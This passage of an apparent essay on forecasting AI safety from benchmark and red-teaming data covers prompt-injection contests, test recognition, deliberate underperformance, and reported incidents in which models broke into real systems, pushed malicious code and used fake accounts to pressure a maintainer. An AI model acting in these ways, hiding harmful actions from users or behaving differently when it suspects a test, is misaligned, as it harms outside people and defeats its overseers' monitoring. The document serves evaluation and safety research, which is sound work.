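A classifier's average accuracy under attack can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, run through Kaggle, in which some teams built image classifiers and others wrote programs that altered pictures slightly to fool them. The organisers ran every attack against every classifier on 5,000 secret pictures and ranked the classifiers by average accuracy. The winner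 averaged 95.3% but got only 11.8% right against the attack that fooled it most often. The classifier with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The attackers in the contest could not inspect the classifiers. When Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the winning method with full knowledge of how it worked, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, its accuracy fell to 0%.

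Defences for language models have a similar history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to have an attack success rate (the share of attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed) near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, the rate was above 90% for most of them. Against one defence, AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The team used a large budget because it wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, rather than how much work it would take. A customer who tried for half an hour would succeed much less often.

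### Two contests for attackers

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing, runs public red-teaming contests in which anyone can try to make AI agents break their rules and win cash prizes for succeeding. Participants don't know which company's model they are attacking. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the contests let participants see each response immediately and use it to plan their next attempt.

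*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers a month-long contest held in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results came out in March 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies supported both contests.

| | 2025 contest | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
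|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The range for 2025 comes from Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%. That can't be a rate per attempt if 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, which would be about 3.4%. It may be a rate per session or per entry submitted for judging. The denominator matters just as much in the arena, where participants could make several attempts before submitting one for judging. They submitted 67,634 entries, so the same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of entries.

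In the 2025 contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. They did especially well with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The arena used only this kind of attack. If the pharmacy chain's assistant reads customer reviews, this is a serious worry, because one person could plant instructions that make the assistant give someone else dangerous advice.

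Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate in the arena, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. They succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini in all 37. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A company that cares about the harm whether or not the user notices should start from these higher rates of harmful action.

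More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on the GPQA Diamond knowledge test was −0.31, but with 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Within the Claude family, larger models resisted attacks better.

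Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended. But the totals include repeated successes in scenarios that somebody had already broken, so they don't show how long it would take to break a new target. They also reflect a small group, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

### From attempts to attackers

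A success rate of 0.5% sounds low because it describes a single attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

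Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% means an attacker needs about twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a modest obstacle for someone who can automate the attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others, so the formula's answer is too high. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario has about a 10% chance of success rather than the 39% the formula gives, and another 400 attempts at that scenario would barely raise that chance.

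The arena's results for Opus 4.5 show this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants may have spread their effort unevenly, which could explain some of the difference, but a more controlled test also found large differences between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one automated attacker made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three.

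Published success rates for repeated attacks are also lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within 10 attempts, and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula gives 79% after eight attempts.

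Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to extrapolate. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that nobody has broken then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) after many attempts N, where α is smaller if more of the requests are very hard to break. Someone who has measured success after n attempts can forecast it for a larger number N:

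success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The team tried this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attack methods and two models. Using 100 attempts per request, it forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applied the independence formula to each request's own measured rate, was off by 12 points. Its forecasts were generally too low because it assumed that any request that had failed 100 times would never succeed.

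For Opus 4.5, the rise from 33.6% to 63% implies an α of about 0.25, and the formula then gives about 79% after 1,000 attempts. This is only an illustration, because two figures are too few to check whether the curve fits.

Learning has the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues' programs drew each attempt afresh, but a person can use a failure to improve the next attempt or borrow an idea that worked elsewhere. If an attacker starts with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, and that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after every ten attempts, the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is just over 60%, compared with 39% without learning. In the published results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, differences between targets evidently outweighed any learning. That may not hold for a skilled attacker who spends weeks on one product, so neither the independence formula nor a fitted curve gives a safe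 upper limit on that attacker's chance of success.

### Failures that models share

An attack that works on one model often works on others. Zou, one of the organisers, said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks in the 2025 contest carried over in this way, depending on the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* adds that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, and warns of correlated failures, in which different systems fail on the same inputs.

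Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 of the arena's successful attacks against all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on other models succeeded against Opus much less often, and none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, did. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

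Correlated failures make a second model less useful as a backup. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its assistant act only when two models agree, and attacks succeed against the first 0.5% of the time and against the second 3%. If the failures were independent, both models would fail in about 1 attempt in 6,700. But if 60% of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, both would fail in 1 attempt in 333, 20 times as often. An attacker who knew about the second model could also look for an attack that beat both. Nasr and colleagues found that their adapted attacks got past several filters used together, although they still consider filters useful against less sophisticated attackers.

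Failures can also spread between companies. If many shops build assistants on similar models, somebody who finds a working attack can use it on all of them in the same week. A failure rate averaged over a year would not show that these failures happened together.

Organisers can also use the successful attacks as a benchmark for new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is probably a real improvement, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer model. Reusing old attacks makes the test fixed again, and a low attack success rate may not last when people start attacking the new model directly.

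### Advantages the arena gave its attackers

Participants in the arena knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and they could read the whole conversation before their attack and see which tools the agent had used. Real attackers would have to find out or guess most of this. The organisers also asked companies to turn off extra filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

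This upper bound applies only to the kind of attack tested in the arena. Participants controlled one piece of text and had one turn to make the agent fail. Someone who can keep a conversation going may do better, and so may a criminal group with more at stake than a share of the arena's $40,000 in prizes. The rates are also averages over people of very different ability, so the best attackers presumably succeeded more than 0.5% of the time even against Opus 4.5.

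Filters lower the risk without removing it. In the test of Opus 4.6 with computer use, safeguards reduced the chance of at least one successful attack within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A forecast for a real product also needs an estimate of how many people will attack it, just as a forecast of ordinary misuse needs the frequency of harmful requests.

The models in both contests are now old. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks, and Zou says some recent models have made "incredible progress". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had rerun the arena several times by August 2026 and was also holding a three-week contest on agents with the software they use in real products. That contest should give a better idea of how products perform than tests of models with their filters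 turned off.

### What to report

Developers publish results that look comparable but aren't. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic published for an agent using a web browser. OpenAI's score suggests a failure rate of 3.7%, less than an eighth of Anthropic's. But OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses in 129 browser environments. Anthropic's stricter test would be expected to produce a higher failure rate even if the two models were equally safe.

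An attack success rate is useful for forecasting only if readers know what the attackers had to work with. The developer should state how many attempts and hours the attackers had, and how much money and computing power. It should also describe their access, including whether they could see the system's instructions, knew its defences and received feedback after each failure. Skill is harder to quantify, but the developer can at least say whether the attackers were professionals, volunteers or programs, and how much of the work the best few did.

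Reports should give results for several attempt limits, because the order can change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, an attack method that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the 15th. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is a good example, since it separates results by setting, number of attempts and use of safeguards.

The most useful addition would be the share of attackers who succeed at least once within their budget. Evaluators can measure this directly, without assuming that attempts are independent.

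Suppose the pharmacy chain hires 30 testers and gives each of them 200 attempts to get a dangerous dose from the assistant. They succeed in 30 of 6,000 attempts, or 0.5%, but all the successes come from six people. The independence formula predicts that 63% of attackers would succeed within 200 attempts, but only 20% of the testers do. If the chain expects 50 attackers of similar skill and persistence in a year, it should plan for about 10 of them to succeed, rather than 32. With only 30 testers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%, or 4 to 19 attackers. Even if none of the testers had succeeded, the true share could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

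## Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use

Ordinary contest entries can't recognise a test and act differently in it, so Kaggle's record can't show how much it matters when a language model does.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant gives dangerous answers to 0.5% of the questions it takes for a test and to 3% of all others. It recognises 99% of benchmark questions as a test and mistakes 5% of customers' questions for one. Then

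benchmark failure rate = 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 3% ≈ 0.5%

website failure rate = 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 2.9%

A second set of benchmark questions would again give about 0.5%, so comparing public and private scores would reveal nothing wrong.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test, or by searching the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

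| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (lying, sabotage and similar) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score better) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the scheming transcripts. In 13 of the 15 scheming tests, the figure was 4% or lower. Low figures are only weakly reassuring because models don't write down everything that influences them.

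Models' awareness of being tested seems to grow with training. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in one reinforcement learning run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended.

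Better tests can be harder for models to recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models they tested could not reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is hard to detect because a low score looks the same whether a model can't do the task or won't. In 2025, AISI tried ten detection methods in an auditing game. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed deliberately, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably.

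One possible check for deliberate underperformance is to train the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score on a hacking test jumps from 20% to 60% after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. But a model that lacked the ability can also learn from examples, so a smaller jump is ambiguous.

The auditing game measured how well people detect underperformance that other people built in, so it doesn't estimate how often released models underperform on their own. Evaluators can also lower a score by accident, and AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. Cheating can make scores too high, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

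### Tests that reached real systems

Researchers can seldom compare a model's behaviour in a simulation with its behaviour when the consequences are real. A few accidents in 2026 provided some evidence.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

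- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic replayed the situation with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, because it continued in most replays.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In replays, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

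The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misconduct this severe. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but four accidents in one kind of exercise are not enough evidence to establish it.

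AISI had a separate incident in July, during an exercise in which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

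These cases don't form a single sample from which to calculate a rate. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, although he thought they all lacked monitoring.

### Replaying the AISI incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's worst case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier progress that Mythos 5 was working from, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions.

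An explicit instruction worked better. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That rate is still worrying given a direct order, but the result suggests that the model responded much more to a prohibition than to information about harm.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. This is a serious problem for any benchmark made up of questions. If the pharmacy's assistant can also place orders, its correct answers about which orders are dangerous are weak evidence that it won't place a dangerous one.

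Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let it continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Anthropic found similar evidence in its own Mythos 5 incident. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

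### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. It counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
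| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might have got past the obstacles.

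The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, possibly because Anthropic improved their training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning generally decreased from one production model to the next, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test.

The other explanation is that newer models were better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Even Mythos 5 identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the question as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but Järviniemi and colleagues don't endorse the second explanation. They write that they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

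For test awareness to explain the whole improvement, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test and hold back in about 98% of runs. This assumes that it would be as willing to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, so that awareness alone brought the rate from 60% down to 1%. GPT-5.2 has shown similar accuracy when asked to recognise tests, correctly classifying at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests. Anthropic's evidence for better training doesn't settle whether awareness explains the improvement, because it also comes from tests that a model might recognise.

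A different kind of awareness could make newer models look worse than they are. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 in a similar exercise. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back in a real system. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

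The measured rate of bad behaviour can therefore fall when a model suspects an alignment test and rise when it believes that nobody real will get hurt. AISI recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports that advice, because Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person.

The simulated rates still aren't forecasts of real ones. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in 9 of 43 real runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. That is well below the simulated rate of 60%, even though it counts such actions of any kind. AISI's simulated exercises began with a record of failed attempts, which may have pushed models towards extreme measures.

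### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the clues in artificial tests by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated grader label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
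4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The similarity isn't surprising, since most of the text in both was real, but it removes one large source of error.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across its GPT-5 models, meaning that a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically go with a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were far bigger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

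| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, the replay predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. In the last two, assuming no change would have given a better forecast. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

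The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence slightly. The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved its method and replaced those forecasts in April 2026, before looking at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. The replay's advantage over forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult test prompts was statistically significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but not with the forecasts from before release (p = 0.13).

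To find out what caused the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The forecasts should then have matched the observed rates almost exactly, but the biggest errors remained. These errors therefore came mostly from the artificial setup, such as a different process for generating replies, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

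Agent sessions are harder to replay because they may include hundreds of tool results that depend on the files and websites of the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. For 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitating model had the original records, the code as it stood then and read-only access to some services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

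Outside evaluators can replay public conversations from WildChat. This correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better 63.9% of the time, so it helps only modestly with close comparisons. Sheahan and Carroll also used it to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking would help much in forecasting rare, severe misconduct.

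### Failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations, then correcting for this oversampling, to catch failures too rare for an ordinary replay.

Suppose software marks 1% of a service's conversations as risky. The developer replays 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the rest, and finds 25 failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall rate is

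0.01 × 25/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 5 per million

An ordinary sample of 100,000 conversations would probably have contained no failures. But even with no failures found in 50,000 unmarked conversations, the failure rate among unmarked conversations could be as high as 60 per million, at 95% confidence. The overall rate could be more than ten times the estimate, unless the developer has good evidence that the software marks nearly all the risky conversations.

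Jones and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, instead extrapolate from test requests. They estimate each request's chance of producing the bad behaviour, even when that chance is too small to show up in a few attempts. The highest chances rise predictably with the number of requests, so the team could forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many requests as it had tested. Like the curve for repeated attacks, this forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. A new product feature that leads people to ask for different things would break that assumption.

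### Scoring a forecast after release

A developer can score a safety forecast in five steps.

1. Before release, record the predicted rate, a range, the kind of traffic it covers and the dates of measurement. Keep the grader's instructions fixed.
2. Record a simple rival forecast, such as the previous version's rate.
3. After release, grade a random sample of real replies. Complaints are a poor substitute, because many customers won't know that an answer was wrong.
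4. Score both forecasts, and publish the misses along with the successes.
5. Replay the released model on its own traffic to see how much of the error came from the setup.

For step 4, Williams and colleagues use a version of log loss. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p and the sample has K failures in N replies,

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A forecaster gets the lowest loss on average by predicting the true rate, but common failures account for most of the total loss. For GPT-5.4, underestimating the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added more to the loss than underestimating the browser trick by a factor of 21, and about 40 times as much as underestimating extremist content by a factor of 3.5. A developer should therefore also report the ratio of observed to predicted rates for each kind of failure, and look especially closely at underestimates of severe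 failures.

The score counts only detected failures. If a grader misses half the failures both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate while the real rate is twice as high. Suppose the pharmacy chain's grader flags 40 of 4,000 dosing answers, or 1%. Pharmacists confirm 30 of those, then check a random 400 of the 3,960 unflagged answers and find 4 dangerous ones. That implies about 40 missed failures in all, so the estimated rate is 70 in 4,000, or 1.75%. Because the estimate rests on just four missed failures, the true rate could be from about 1.0% to 3.3%, so the chain can't yet say it is below 2%.

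Checking unflagged cases can reverse the verdict on a system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a widely used hospital model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Doctors who reviewed only the alerts would have seen the false alarms but not the missed patients.

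Even a deliberate search can miss serious failures. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. It also found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about being in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

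New kinds of failure are harder still to detect, because no grader is checking for them. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of 700,000 conversations should catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. They assumed that the auditors would always notice a failure that appears ten times. A developer can test that assumption by planting ten examples of an unfamiliar failure in the sample and seeing whether the auditors find it.

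## Building a safety case on benchmark scores

Checking real replies after release can show that a forecast was wrong, but by then customers have already read those replies. To justify the release, a company has to argue from what it knows beforehand, and a safety case requires it to write that argument down.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The pharmacy chain already has its objective (fewer than 2% of dosing answers are dangerous) and its evidence (20 dangerous answers to 2,000 benchmark questions). The scope is this version of the assistant, on this website, with a pharmacist reading each dosing answer before the customer does.

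The argument has to extend the result first to other questions of the same kind, then to customers' real questions, to people who want a dangerous dose, to behaviour outside a test and to answers that could hurt someone. Statistics on the 2,000 answers can justify only the first of these inferences. Each of the others needs its own evidence, and if any inference is unsupported, the argument fails, however good the score is.

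Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a similar document called a Validity Case. It is meant for systems that make claims about people, such as hiring software that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job. The institution using the system must show that the output means what it is supposed to mean, that the evidence supports the claim in the setting studied, and that this support extends to the people and setting where the system will be used. They warn that randomly splitting data into training and test sets can leave the same misleading clue in both. The compression setting that separated genuine from forged cards in the DeepID contest would have been in both sets after such a split.

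Their template also requires the institution to state in advance what it will do if the justification fails, such as permitting only a narrower use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions. Many benchmark reports include no such plan, and the chain would need one as soon as a pharmacist found something alarming.

### Arguments that a model can't and arguments that it won't

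*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the arguments for an AI system's safety into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that outside measures would prevent one (control), or that the system would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness). The fourth category, deference, is for much more powerful systems and relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

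Benchmark scores most often appear in arguments about inability and trustworthiness. An inability argument might rest on a low score on a hacking test, while a trustworthiness argument might rest on a low rate of harmful replies. The same flaw in testing can affect these two numbers in opposite ways, even though both look reassuring.

| Source of error | Low score on a test of dangerous ability | Low failure rate on a test of behaviour |
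|---|---|---|
| Reporting the highest of many scores | Overstates ability, which errs towards caution | Makes the model look too safe |
| Leaked questions | Overstates ability, which errs towards caution | Makes the model look too safe if it has learned to handle those questions |
| Few test items | Could err either way | Could err either way |
| Different conditions in use | Understates ability if users have better tools | Makes the model look too safe if real requests are harder to refuse |
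| Deliberate attack | Understates ability if attackers can retrain or re-equip the model | Makes the model look too safe |
| The model recognises the test | Understates ability if it underperforms on purpose | Makes the model look too safe if it behaves better when watched |

The first row affects which scores an assessor should ask for. If a developer runs a hacking test in 20 setups and reports the highest score, luck and selection make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a tolerable mistake in an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the developer tests for harmful replies and reports the best of 20 results, the model looks safer than it is. An assessor should ask for the highest score from any setup on a test of dangerous ability, and for the release version's score on a test of behaviour, using questions that nobody used to choose that version.

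As an exception to the last row, recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Some of the models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations behaved worse when they believed that no real person could get hurt.

A high score on a test of dangerous ability can by itself defeat an inability argument, since a model that has broken into a realistic, well-defended network has shown that it can. If the score is low, the developer still has to show that the test used good tools and enough attempts, and that the model was trying. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) addresses the hardest version of this problem, in which a system hides its true abilities and goals while pursuing something its developers don't want.

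Inability arguments are already failing for the strongest models in some areas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

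A safety case for such a model has to rely on control and trustworthiness. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers of much more dangerous systems could argue that their safeguards work (control) or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe (trustworthiness). These arguments are harder to support with scores than arguments about ability, because evaluators testing ability can at least ask the model to do its best, while those testing behaviour have to find out what it does without being asked.

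Feakins and colleagues work through a case of this kind. It combines deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, with the ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model might be deceptive, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so the developer needs another reason to trust the result.

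### Ten failures in 2,000

A trustworthiness argument can still use a score if it allows for the errors. For example, a chat service might receive 10,000 harmful requests a day. Before release, the company tests its model on 2,000 harmful prompts and gets 10 dangerous replies, a failure rate of 0.5%. A naive forecast applies that rate to the daily requests and predicts 50 failures a day.

The first correction is for luck in the choice of prompts. To find a one-sided 95% upper bound, look for the failure rate p at which a test of this size would produce 10 or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

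P(10 or fewer failures in 2,000 trials at rate p) = 0.05

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.85%, or 85 failures a day. The bound is one-sided because the company only needs to guard against a true rate higher than the measured one.

The second correction is for the difference between the test prompts and real requests. Multiplying by a shift factor is a simple way to include it:

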